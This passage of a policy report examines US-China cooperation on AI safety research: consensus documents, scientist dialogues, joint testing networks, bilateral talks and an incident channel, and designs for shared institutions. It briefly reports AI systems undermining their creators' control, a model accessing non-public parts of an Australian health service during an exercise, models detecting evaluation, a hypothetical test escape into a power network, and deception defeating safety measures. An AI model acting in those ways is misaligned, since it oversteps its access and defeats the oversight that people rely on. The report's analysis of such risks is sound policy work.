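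More than 100 people from 13 countries came to a second meeting in May 2026, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* followed in July. Contributors included employees of the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group, as well as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Company participation was better than in the International AI Safety Report. Contributors also came from government bodies in Britain, the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea, but none came from an American government agency. All contributors spoke for themselves, not for their employers.

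The organizers started with research proposals drawn partly from the International AI Safety Report. They sent a draft to the steering committee and everyone attending, then revised it several times after written comments and in-person discussion. They aimed to record points of broad agreement, so a reader can't tell which proposals failed or who objected to them.

The 2026 priorities include:

- harder tests of whether AI can carry out cyberattacks, and tools that help defenders fix flaws faster;
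- safeguards for open models that users can't easily remove by retraining them;
- tests that still work when a model can tell that someone is testing it;
- ways to check the AI systems that developers now use to supervise other AI systems;
- hardware that would let companies or states prove they are keeping a promise without revealing trade secrets.

The last of these is close to the verification research in the Venice plan. The contributors also name several "areas of mutual interest", where rivals could cooperate while losing little competitive advantage. They include some verification methods, risk-management standards and risk evaluations, as well as agreed thresholds for unacceptable danger.

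The contributors to the consensus cite Bucknall and colleagues as a source for the idea that verification and protocols are relatively safe to share, and Ben Bucknall was himself a contributor, so the consensus is not independent support for that earlier finding. It does show that people from Huawei and Alibaba were willing to put their names to a document containing the idea, which is useful evidence about attitudes but not about the size of the risks.

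The contributors also concede that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. A joint research fund wouldn't provide those incentives. The consensus also includes no funding and no plan for dividing the work between countries.

### The International Dialogues as a working forum

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, where the Venice plan originated, are smaller and more political. Bengio, Yao, Zhang and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, started them in 2023, and the non-profit Safe AI Forum runs them. Gardels compares them to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons and, in his account, helped bring about several arms control treaties.

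| Meeting | Date | Main subject of the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford | October 2023 | Joint action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing | March 2024 | "Red lines" that AI development should not cross |
| Venice | September 2024 | AI safety as a global public good |
| Shanghai | July 2025 | AI systems that deceive people or escape their control |
| London | April 2026 | AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

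At each meeting, the participants talk for two or three days and sign a joint statement. In Beijing and Shanghai, they then presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and company executives. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* reports that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm". After the Shanghai meeting, Geoffrey Hinton discussed AI safety privately with Chinese officials, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

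The forum has access to the Chinese government. The signatories in Shanghai included two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. The American signatories of the first four statements came from universities, companies and think tanks, and none was listed with a federal agency.

Access hasn't yet led to much visible action. In Beijing, the scientists wanted to prohibit AI systems that could deceive their creators. Sixteen months later, in their Shanghai statement, they said that some existing systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control. By their account, developers were approaching or had already crossed one of the proposed red lines. In response, they asked for red lines that countries could verify and an international body to coordinate them.

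The London meeting turned to threats from non-state actors. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) summarizes the meeting's warning that within a year, groups with little technical skill would have some of the cyberattack capabilities of states. The signatories asked governments to protect critical infrastructure, strengthen safeguards on frontier models and improve testing. The subject was probably a shrewd choice, since neither Washington nor Beijing wants criminals or terrorists to have these capabilities.

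The dialogues produce agreed positions rather than research, but they help researchers meet. In March 2026, for example, the Safe AI Forum took a delegation to Tsinghua for a seminar on safety.

All three projects depend heavily on the same people. Eight of the 14 members of the 2026 Singapore steering committee had signed at least one of the dialogues' statements, and a ninth, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory, had attended the Shanghai meeting. All four founders of the dialogues sat on that committee and served as chair or senior advisers for the second International AI Safety Report. Agreement across the three projects' documents is therefore weaker evidence of a worldwide consensus than agreement among three separate groups would be. The overlap also makes the projects vulnerable if a few scientists retire or can no longer travel, a weakness shared by the polio exchange between Albert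 Sabin and Mikhail Chumakov.

### Safety research in China

Chinese institutions produce a lot of AI safety research, as the Emerging Technology Observatory broadly defines it. Their output grew by 365% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 66% for American institutions. Tsinghua published 588 papers and the Chinese Academy of Sciences 494, behind only Carnegie Mellon with 646. Tsinghua had the largest number of highly cited safety papers of any institution, although the average Chinese paper received fewer citations than the average American one (36 compared with 48).

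Safety is still a small part of AI research in both countries. It made up about 2% of AI papers worldwide between 2018 and 2023, and Chinese authors were less prominent in it than in AI research generally.

Much of the work comes from universities and state-backed laboratories. Shanghai AI Laboratory has a team for the safety of large models, led by Shao Jing, and Peking University has a Center for AI Safety and Governance. According to Concordia AI, Shao and researchers from Peking and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities discussed the weaknesses of current alignment methods with Dawn Song of Berkeley. Their discussion covered AI agents and models that handle images as well as text. American researchers work on the same problems. China has also set up a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) sees as an opportunity for outsiders to work with Chinese experts.

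The thousands of papers in English show that a good deal of Chinese safety research is open to anyone, but they can't show what fraction is open, because the count excludes research that companies or the military keep private. It also excludes papers published only in Chinese, so it understates the amount of open work.

Company research is particularly hard to judge from papers, because a developer can do important safety work on its own models and publish few academic papers about it. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu together published 363 safety papers from 2019 to 2024, only slightly more than Microsoft alone. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two of China's best-known model developers, were not among the ten companies with the most papers, and neither were OpenAI and Anthropic.

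### Obstacles to working together

American researchers with Chinese partners have had to worry about government investigations as well as the sanctions and export checks described earlier. In 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, which investigated research links with China to try to stop intellectual property theft. The Biden administration ended it in 2022, but according to a news report carried by ArcaMax, other restrictions continued and Congress was considering reviving the programme and banning much joint research.

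The same report dates the decline in joint research to the launch of the China Initiative. Scientific American reports that, across all the sciences, the share of Chinese papers with an American co-author fell by 6.4 percentage points between 2017 and 2023, the largest fall for any partner country in the analysis. But the share peaked the year before the initiative began. China's total output also nearly doubled between 2018 and 2023, and a growing scientific power can do more without foreign help. The pandemic then kept researchers at home. Investigations probably account for part of the fall. Studies of the life sciences provide more direct evidence, linking American investigations to less collaboration.

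Joint papers by American and Chinese researchers fell by 5% overall in 2021, but AI was an exception, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory. This fits the later turning point that Zhang and colleagues found for AI and suggests that the early restrictions harmed collaboration more in other fields.

A sharper restriction came in March 2026, when NeurIPS announced that it would not review or publish papers from institutions under American sanctions. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) describes the uproar that followed. The year before, China had overtaken the United States in papers presented at the conference, and Tsinghua had replaced Google as the largest contributor. A rule based on an author's employer applies equally to a paper on keeping AI under human control and one on guiding missiles, so it can block the exchanges that carry the least risk.

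Limits on travel matter too, because partnerships often start when a student or researcher moves abroad. Gallo and colleagues note that the United States restricts the movement of people as well as knowledge. The effect of visas alone is hard to isolate because travel restrictions overlapped with the investigations and the pandemic.

Restrictions also push Chinese scientists towards other partners. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, an analysis of critical technologies by the Australian think tank ASPI, ranks Saudi Arabia eighth among China's research partners in 2024, up from 46th in 2005. Russia fell in the ranking at first but has been climbing since the late 2010s. If this shift continues, American researchers will have fewer personal contacts in Chinese laboratories, including those that work on safety.

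China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a student prize essay, argues that joint research on AI governance intensified under the second Trump administration even as official cooperation broke down. The meetings in Singapore and London support the claim that scientists kept talking. The NeurIPS figures show that joint technical work held roughly steady, which is less than the essay suggests but still notable given the poor state of relations.

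Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises on AI governance, has proposed "safe zones" in which American and Chinese researchers could work on safety technology and common standards, according to Tsinghua University. Both governments would need to give these zones legal protection. Otherwise an American university would still have to run checks on every Chinese partner, and a cautious university might decide the project wasn't worth the risk.

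## Government testing institutes and official talks

Scientists can write a paper together without much official help, but a joint research fund would need governments to pay for it and decide what each side could see. Ten governments and their institutes already test AI models together, but China does not take part. The United States and China have started official talks, which by early December 2026 had produced an agreement to warn each other about serious AI incidents but no joint research.

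### A network without China

Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched an international network of AI safety institutes at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, the network's founding document, the Seoul Statement, set no specific goals and listed only what cooperation "may include", such as coordinating research and developing tests together. CGIAR, the crop research network, also attracted governments by asking for few commitments.

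The members first met in San Francisco on November 21, 2024. They were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul Statement but did not become members, while Kenya became one without signing.

At the launch, the US Commerce Department announced more than $11 million in research commitments, mainly on the risks of synthetic content such as faked images and voices. South Korea promised $7.2 million over four years. USAID, which the Trump administration dismantled the following year, was to provide another $3.8 million. Each member kept control of its own money rather than creating a common fund.

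CSIS expected the institutes to save time and money by dividing up the work, and hoped that common definitions would help companies sell the same product in many countries. It also compared AI safety to the brakes on a car, which let people drive faster. In the risk compensation models described earlier, that effect is a danger.

In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. In the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, officials attributed the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, but did not explain why the new name omitted "safety". Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, noted that others had already dropped the word. Britain's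 institute had replaced "Safety" with "Security" that February, and the American one had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. The new name probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network, and the British announcement still listed the United States as a member.

The group now focuses on how to test AI models. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* describes a later meeting in Seoul, where members continued working on shared advice for evaluators.

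### What the joint tests found

| Published | What the institutes tested | Models | Leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | General knowledge, invented answers and use of several languages | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | United States, Britain, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Whether models follow safety rules in ten languages | Two open models | Singapore, Japan, Britain |
| July 2025 | Whether AI agents leak data, help with fraud or carry out cyberattacks | Open and closed models | Britain, Singapore, Japan |

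The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* calls the November 2024 exercise a "proof-of-concept", meant to show how institutes in different countries could test the same model. This is difficult because a model's score depends on the wording of the questions, the model's settings and the way testers mark its answers. Two institutes can therefore get different scores for the same model without either making a mistake.

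The language exercise used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in languages including Mandarin, Cantonese, Telugu and Swahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm. The institutes had both people and AI models judge the answers, and their judgments sometimes differed. If the AI judge is less accurate in one language than another, a model can appear safer in Japanese than in French even when its answers are equally safe in both.

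Agents are even harder to compare, because their tasks are long and small differences add up. If an agent needs 20 steps to finish a task and succeeds at each step 98% of the time in one laboratory, it will finish the task about 67% of the time. If slightly different software in another laboratory lowers the success rate per step to 95%, it will finish only about 36% of the time. The institutes therefore concentrated on how to run such tests and paid less attention to which model did best. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

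The United States helped lead the trial run but is not listed as a participant in the next two exercises. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists the other nine members as participants in the language exercise, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists the same nine for the agent tests. The network continued testing without the country that has the leading AI companies, but it can't go long without US participation if it wants to influence those companies.

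The exercises are good evidence that institutes in friendly countries can test models together cheaply. They are weaker evidence that rivals could do the same, because the members relied mostly on published tests and had little reason to suspect one another of cheating. If an American and a Chinese laboratory got different scores for the same model, each might suspect the other of manipulating the result, so rivals would need agreed methods even more than allies do.

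### Whether to admit Chinese institutes

China had not signed the Seoul Statement and had no national institute to send to San Francisco. In February 2025, several Chinese institutions, including Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, presented a joint counterpart to the foreign institutes. This removed one practical obstacle to China's participation, but a political one remained. CSIS listed extending American leadership among the network's main benefits, an aim that is hard to reconcile with including China.

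The members can examine China's open models without its help. Chinese participation would benefit them more if it led developers there to act on the results. A company in Beijing is more likely to fix a fault if a Chinese institute helped find it and write the test. CSIS also warned that companies would waste a lot of effort if ten jurisdictions each demanded a different proof of safety. Leaving China out will probably lead to at least two sets of methods.

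If a Chinese member joined the network, the others would find it harder to discuss sensitive results, particularly on cyberattacks and weapons. China could also bring unrelated disputes into the network, as it did when it kept a Taiwanese vegetable centre out of CGIAR. The Chinese counterpart is a coalition of existing institutions, so it is unclear whether it could commit China's government or its AI companies to anything.

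The most serious objection to admitting China to the network is that the United States might leave in response. American participation already looks limited, and a network with China but without the United States would have less influence over the most capable models.

Observer status would avoid much of this trouble. Chinese researchers could help with language tests and advice that the network intends to publish, while members kept cybersecurity work to themselves. The network would risk little, since Chinese experts can already read its published advice. Rejecting such an arrangement on principle would also be odd for Washington, which now expects to exchange testing methods directly with Beijing.

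### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first meeting devoted to AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. They issued no joint statement, and no second round took place while Joe Biden was president. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls talks in September 2026 the countries' first AI dialogue, but the Geneva meeting took place more than two years earlier.

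In Lima on November 16, 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first agreement between the two leaders about a specific danger from AI. Neither side gave up much, since neither wanted to let a machine make that decision, and the agreement included no way to verify compliance. It also did not address how far AI could shape the warnings and advice that leaders receive before they decide.

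At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi agreed to start new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). That month Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists.

On September 20, Bessent discussed a communication channel for AI with Chinese officials in New York. The China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the discussion as part of wider trade consultations. Economic officials were therefore handling AI alongside tariffs, which may have helped the AI talks progress but also means that trade disputes could disrupt them.

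Xi then made a state visit to Washington. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Their announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical and mention neither research nor money. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese government went on calling it AI.

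Bessent gave more detail on November 10. He expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before their release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be the closest the two governments have come to sharing safety research. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary did not mention testing, so the exchange was an American expectation and not yet a published agreement.

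Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, for about an hour. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview he gave a narrower version, that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. The broad version could cover a drone choosing its target, while a general's approval of the campaign might be enough to satisfy the narrow one. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

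The governments had planned another round of the AI dialogue for November but had not announced a separate date by November 17. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the leaders may have treated their conversation there as part of it.

#### Talks in the middle of a technology dispute

The AI talks continued despite several disputes. Shortly before a Chinese internet conference in early November, Washington ordered civilian agencies to remove the Chinese developer DeepSeek's products from their systems, according to People's Daily Online's *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should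 involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent considered the military agreement separate from this competition.

That is mildly encouraging, but the talks are only months old and depend heavily on two men. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). IIASA, the Cold War research institute near Vienna, nearly collapsed when relations worsened, even though it had a charter, dues and members from ten other countries, all of which the AI dialogue lacks.

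### What would count as an incident

Commentators have compared the new incident channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. A warning sent through it could keep one government from mistaking an AI accident for an attack. Suppose an American model escaped a test and broke into a Chinese power company's network. Without a warning, Beijing might assume the US government had ordered the break-in.

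But neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel, what would have to be reported or what should happen after an alert. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could still misread a technical failure as an attack.

It can be hard to decide which governments to alert about an AI incident. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during an internal exercise, one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. The company found no evidence that the model had opened any patient's records. Australia would want to know, but it isn't obvious that China would need an alert. Without one, Chinese officials might not hear about a fault that could later affect their own systems.

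GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) suggests a definition of reportable events that the two governments could use. It would cover stolen model weights, harmful cyberattacks by AI acting on its own, failed safeguards against biological weapons, deception that defeats safety measures and serious loss of control. Developers would report such events within about 72 hours. That deadline is reasonable for a regulator investigating an accident, but far too slow for a government that thinks it is under attack. An emergency line would need to carry a first warning within minutes or hours, before anyone knew exactly what had happened.

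Secrecy also limits what governments will report. A hotline for reporting accidents could still be useful, but the Chinese government is unlikely to learn through it about discoveries like the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found.

Having a channel also does not guarantee that anyone will answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The AI channel will therefore need rules on who must respond, and regular practice in calm periods.

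### Similar rules in separate countries

The GCSP article, which draws on a report by the Strategic Foresight Group, argues that governments are already converging on how to handle extreme risks, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. The article cites a South Korean decree and a Chinese framework that both use a threshold of roughly 10²⁶ training calculations to identify the most powerful models. An American draft bill would set a comparable threshold.

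Proposals for testing models before release have also appeared in both the United States and China. In June 2026, Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model. In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have written a framework that calls for tests of extreme risks before release.

The article's list is headed "the four risks nobody disputes", but the text describes loss of control as the most debated. Its examples mix laws with drafts and voluntary frameworks. Even so, they show that officials in both countries could understand each other's tests. This is close to what Matt Sheehan called "safety in parallel", which doesn't require a treaty. But similar rules don't create shared research, and each country would still have to trust that the other enforced its own.

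### China's organization, the United Nations and Paris

In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang called for a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely based in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The proposal emphasizes helping poorer countries obtain and use AI, so it could win wide support while doing little for research on controlling the most powerful systems. American officials are also unlikely to fund an organization that China designed and would host, much as the Soviet Union stayed out of CGIAR.

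Chinese officials have also become more willing to discuss extreme risks. In November 2026, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) could threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication. Officials who want to work on loss of control can now cite a party journal, which makes the subject safer for them to raise, though the essay doesn't set policy or commit China to any spending.

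In 2024 the United States and China supported each other's AI resolutions at the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted an American one on safe AI and then a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. In August 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, with no more than two from any country, to assess the effects of AI. The United States voted against the list of members in February 2026 but lost by 117 votes to 2. The panel has no laboratory and, like the International AI Safety Report, assesses existing research.

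On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. A year is very little time to reach an agreement that Washington opposes in principle. Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States and China did not sign. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate," but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

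Leading American developers have joined the Paris Call, but neither rival government has. The UN panel includes experts from around the world but lacks Washington's support. The bilateral channel is narrower than either, but it is the only one of the three that commits both governments to share information with each other.

### The dispute over cooperation

One argument for talks doesn't depend on trusting China. The former American officials Chow interviewed said talks would give Washington insight into China's progress, risks and vulnerabilities. The nuclear test experiment of 1988 gave American scientists this kind of insight. But Chinese officials can learn from the Americans too, and if China thinks the talks are mainly for gathering intelligence, it may send diplomats who know little about the technology.

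In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) argue that the two countries have plenty to discuss even though neither is ready to slow down. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, but warned that distrust could get in the way. Both proposals are modest and fit the research that Bucknall and colleagues consider least risky to share.

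The Trump administration objects mainly to international control. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". In Shenzhen, Trump repeated his opposition to global regulation, while Xi called for the two countries to work together on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent has also argued that keeping America's lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks.

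These positions are compatible with the incident channel that the same administration negotiated, but much harder to reconcile with a joint fund, because its research might narrow America's lead.

The strongest case against deeper cooperation rests on China's past conduct. In July 2024 Beijing suspended talks on nuclear arms control because the United States had sold weapons to Taiwan. It could also suspend cooperation on AI safety over an unrelated dispute, which would disrupt any laboratory that depended on Chinese money or staff. The United States, for its part, might hesitate to tighten chip controls for fear of losing a joint research programme. Neither government can yet check most of what the other says about its most advanced models.

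This is a good reason not to make essential safety work depend on China, but a weak objection to exchanging testing methods, which either side could stop doing without losing much. American governments have also interrupted cooperation for political reasons, as Reagan did with the Soviet Union, so a Chinese official could make much the same case against relying on Washington.

Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami in mid-December, and their countries' trade truce expires on January 10, 2027. If the truce breaks down but the incident channel stays open, supporters will have better evidence that the two governments can keep AI safety separate from their other disputes.

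## Designs for a shared AI safety institution

*US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) describes the incident channel between Washington and Beijing as little more than an open line between Scott Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng. The channel has no technical staff of its own. Joint research would need laboratories, people to choose the projects, annual funding, and a way to study models owned by companies. Researchers have been designing institutions to provide these since at least 2022, but few of their designs make the United States and China founding partners.

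### The main proposals

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho and colleagues, 2023) describes an AI Safety Project modeled on the largest physics collaborations. Leading researchers would work with skilled engineers and a large supply of computing power, and AI developers would agree to let them study advanced models. Ho and colleagues expected the American and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups to start the project and other countries to join later. The staff would publish their safety findings, but members could own other inventions jointly or license them cheaply. That rule would cause trouble between rivals because some results, such as better ways of training with human feedback, fit both categories.

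In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (2023), Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues proposed a consortium of AI developers and independent testers that would decide which tests mattered most, assign them to testers and develop standards. The field was tiny at the time, and their incomplete list from September 2023 has six outside organizations that tested for large-scale risks, with partners given for only two. The consortium was meant to fix poor coordination among companies, testers and regulators, who find it difficult to coordinate even when their governments are friendly.

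*Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues, May 2022) proposed a Multilateral AI Research Institute at an American university for the United States and "like-minded" allies. It would do many kinds of AI research, partly to show that technology built on democratic values could compete with technology built on authoritarian ones. China would be very unlikely to qualify for membership, but an institution shared by rivals could borrow two features of the proposal. Members could contribute hardware, data or staff as well as money, and governments would set broad priorities while an independent academic committee chose the projects.

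CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, lets its members share machines that none of them could afford alone. Chatham House, a British think tank, describes a similar laboratory for AI that would have its own data centres and negotiate with companies for access to their models. CERN's 23 member states have one vote each, and its council decides by simple majority. Under that rule, smaller members of an AI laboratory could outvote the United States and China even if those two paid most of the bill. CERN's council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. An institution for rivals would need to make such suspensions harder, since it would have to survive crises of that kind.

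Of the five proposals, only Anthony De Luca-Baratta's, in The National Interest, starts with joint American and Chinese funding. He models the institution on IIASA, the Cold War systems analysis institute, and would limit its work to research that nobody needs to keep secret. In a weaker version, each government would fund grants at home and the researchers would meet every year.

| Design | Main work | Members | Money | Staff | Access to models |
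|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Project (2023) | Large-scale safety research | Western governments, companies and civil society first, others later | Shared contributions | Leading experts, some also working for companies | Agreements with developers |
| Evaluation consortium (2023) | Choosing and assigning tests, setting standards | Developers and outside testers | No funder yet | Members' own testers | Developers belong to the consortium |
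| Multilateral institute (2022) | AI research in general | United States and allies | Sliding scale, in money or in kind | Permanent staff and visitors at a university | Rented computers at first, perhaps its own later |
| CERN-style laboratory | Safety research in shared facilities | States, with one vote each | Direct from governments | Its own researchers | Negotiated with companies |
| Institute like IIASA | Non-secret alignment research | United States and China | Both governments | Researchers from around the world | No special access |

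Ho and colleagues, like Chatham House, worry that a new institute might draw safety researchers away from AI companies, where they can observe powerful systems being developed. Ho and colleagues suggest that researchers hold posts in both places. That is sensible among allies, but an American developer would probably not want an employee who knows its secrets to also work alongside Chinese researchers. A joint institute would therefore have to recruit mostly from universities and public laboratories.

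### How the proposals changed in 2025 and 2026

The popular slogan "CERN for AI" has several meanings. GCSP asked whether it meant a central facility, a network or a shared fund, and whether the money would go to safety research or to training frontier models. In Europe it now often means a project to help Europe compete in AI. Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* (2025) argues that competing in large general-purpose models costs more than any one European government or company can afford. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Holger Hoos, an AI professor in Aachen, and his colleague Morten Irgens called for a single centre to restore Europe's technological sovereignty. Both plans aim to help Europe catch up with the United States and China, so those two countries have little reason to help pay for them.

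Another approach is to work with allies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) combines domestic rules and two institutions modelled on nuclear ones with a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies. A paper from researchers at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, considers a joint international AI laboratory in case countries choose ambitious cooperation (summarized by PYMNTS). The most relevant recent work for rivals, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), is narrower. Its Chinese and Western authors examine what the two countries could check about each other's AI and the limits of those checks.

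*A CERN for AI is a distraction* questions whether a research institution is the right goal. It holds that AI safety mainly lacks enforcement and political will, and recommends a treaty with red lines now and an inspection body next. This criticism is fair for a general research fund but weaker for research on verification, because inspectors can't enforce a red line without a reliable way to tell whether someone has crossed it.

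Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, thinks an AI version of CERN is unlikely to work and prefers a body like the UN's climate panel, which assesses existing research. Such a body would be cheaper and would suit a field whose researchers are scattered around the world. But the International AI Safety Report already does much of this work, and the available research limits how good any assessment can be. Ho and colleagues note that a recent climate assessment drew on 14,000 scientific papers, while research on the risks of advanced AI was scarce.

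In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage calls the lack of a detailed plan that fits the interests of companies and countries the biggest obstacle to a CERN for AI. Until a plan specifies who would run a joint institution, what it would cost and what each government could refuse to hand over, it is hard to tell whether Washington or Beijing would reject it.

### What CERN and ITER suggest about speed

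CERN took years to set up, even though its founders were neighbours on good terms. According to Seifert's *All sounds good except when you look*, the physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a multinational laboratory in 1949, and 11 countries signed a first agreement 26 months later. CERN formally began in 1954. Its Large Hadron Collider later took more than 10,000 scientists and engineers about a decade to design and build.

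ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, is a better comparison for an institution shared by rivals, because the United States, China and Russia all belong to it. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev backed joint fusion research at their first summit in 1985. The United States left in the late 1990s and rejoined in 2003, the year China joined. Seven members signed the founding agreement in 2006 and hoped to start the reactor around 2016. In 2024 the project moved the start of research to 2034.

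ITER's delays have a lot to do with how its members contribute. Europe, as host, covers about 45% of the cost and the other six members about 9% each, mostly by delivering finished parts. Each country's industry learns from the work, which makes the arrangement easier to justify at home. But the parts have to fit together in a single machine, so one late or faulty component can delay the whole project. ITER is evidence that rivals will keep contributing to a shared project when relations are bad, but also that they may be slow to finish it.

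An AI institute could avoid much of this. Chatham House points out that AI chips and servers are modular, so a laboratory can start with a few and add more. Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues recommended renting computers first and perhaps building a facility later. They also preferred using an existing university to creating a new organization, and noted that most of the 18 national AI institutes the United States announced in 2020 and 2021 were already running by 2022.

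Diplomacy is hard to speed up. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) took six years to go from proposal to charter, and at that pace an institution proposed today would open in 2032. CERN rests on a binding treaty, and *The European Commission is playing with words*, a Science Business article, credits that treaty with making CERN's growth possible. A treaty would give an AI institution similar protection, but in the United States it would normally need the support of two-thirds of the Senate. It makes more sense to start with parallel grants and existing institutes, and to negotiate a treaty only if the work proves useful.

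### Which lessons from the past still apply

The past programmes that rivals or would-be rivals shared had advantages that AI alignment lacks.

| | Smallpox eradication | Crop research | AI alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remedy | A vaccine that doctors had used for 150 years | Known breeding methods, with better varieties still to find | No reliable method for very advanced systems |
| Endpoint | No more cases, which outsiders could confirm | None, but farmers could measure their harvests | None, and a new model can bring back an old problem |
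| Commercial value | Low | Moderate | High |
| Who had to adopt the result | Every affected country | Any farmer who wanted to | Developers of frontier models |

Because alignment has no known remedy, an alignment programme has to pay several teams to try different ideas and accept that most will fail. That spending is harder to defend to a parliament or a finance ministry than that of the smallpox programme, which could use most of its budget to deliver a vaccine that worked.

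Alignment's lack of a clear endpoint also makes fundraising harder. Smallpox officials struggled to keep governments interested even as the number of affected countries fell, and alignment has no similar measure of progress. A joint programme could run for fixed five-year terms, with outside reviews like those of the crop centres, and set smaller goals that people can check, such as a test that gives the same result in both countries.

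The most serious difference between AI and vaccine production is AI's commercial value, which means that companies hold the most important research material. A vaccine factory had little to lose by publishing its methods, but a leading AI developer could lose its main advantage.

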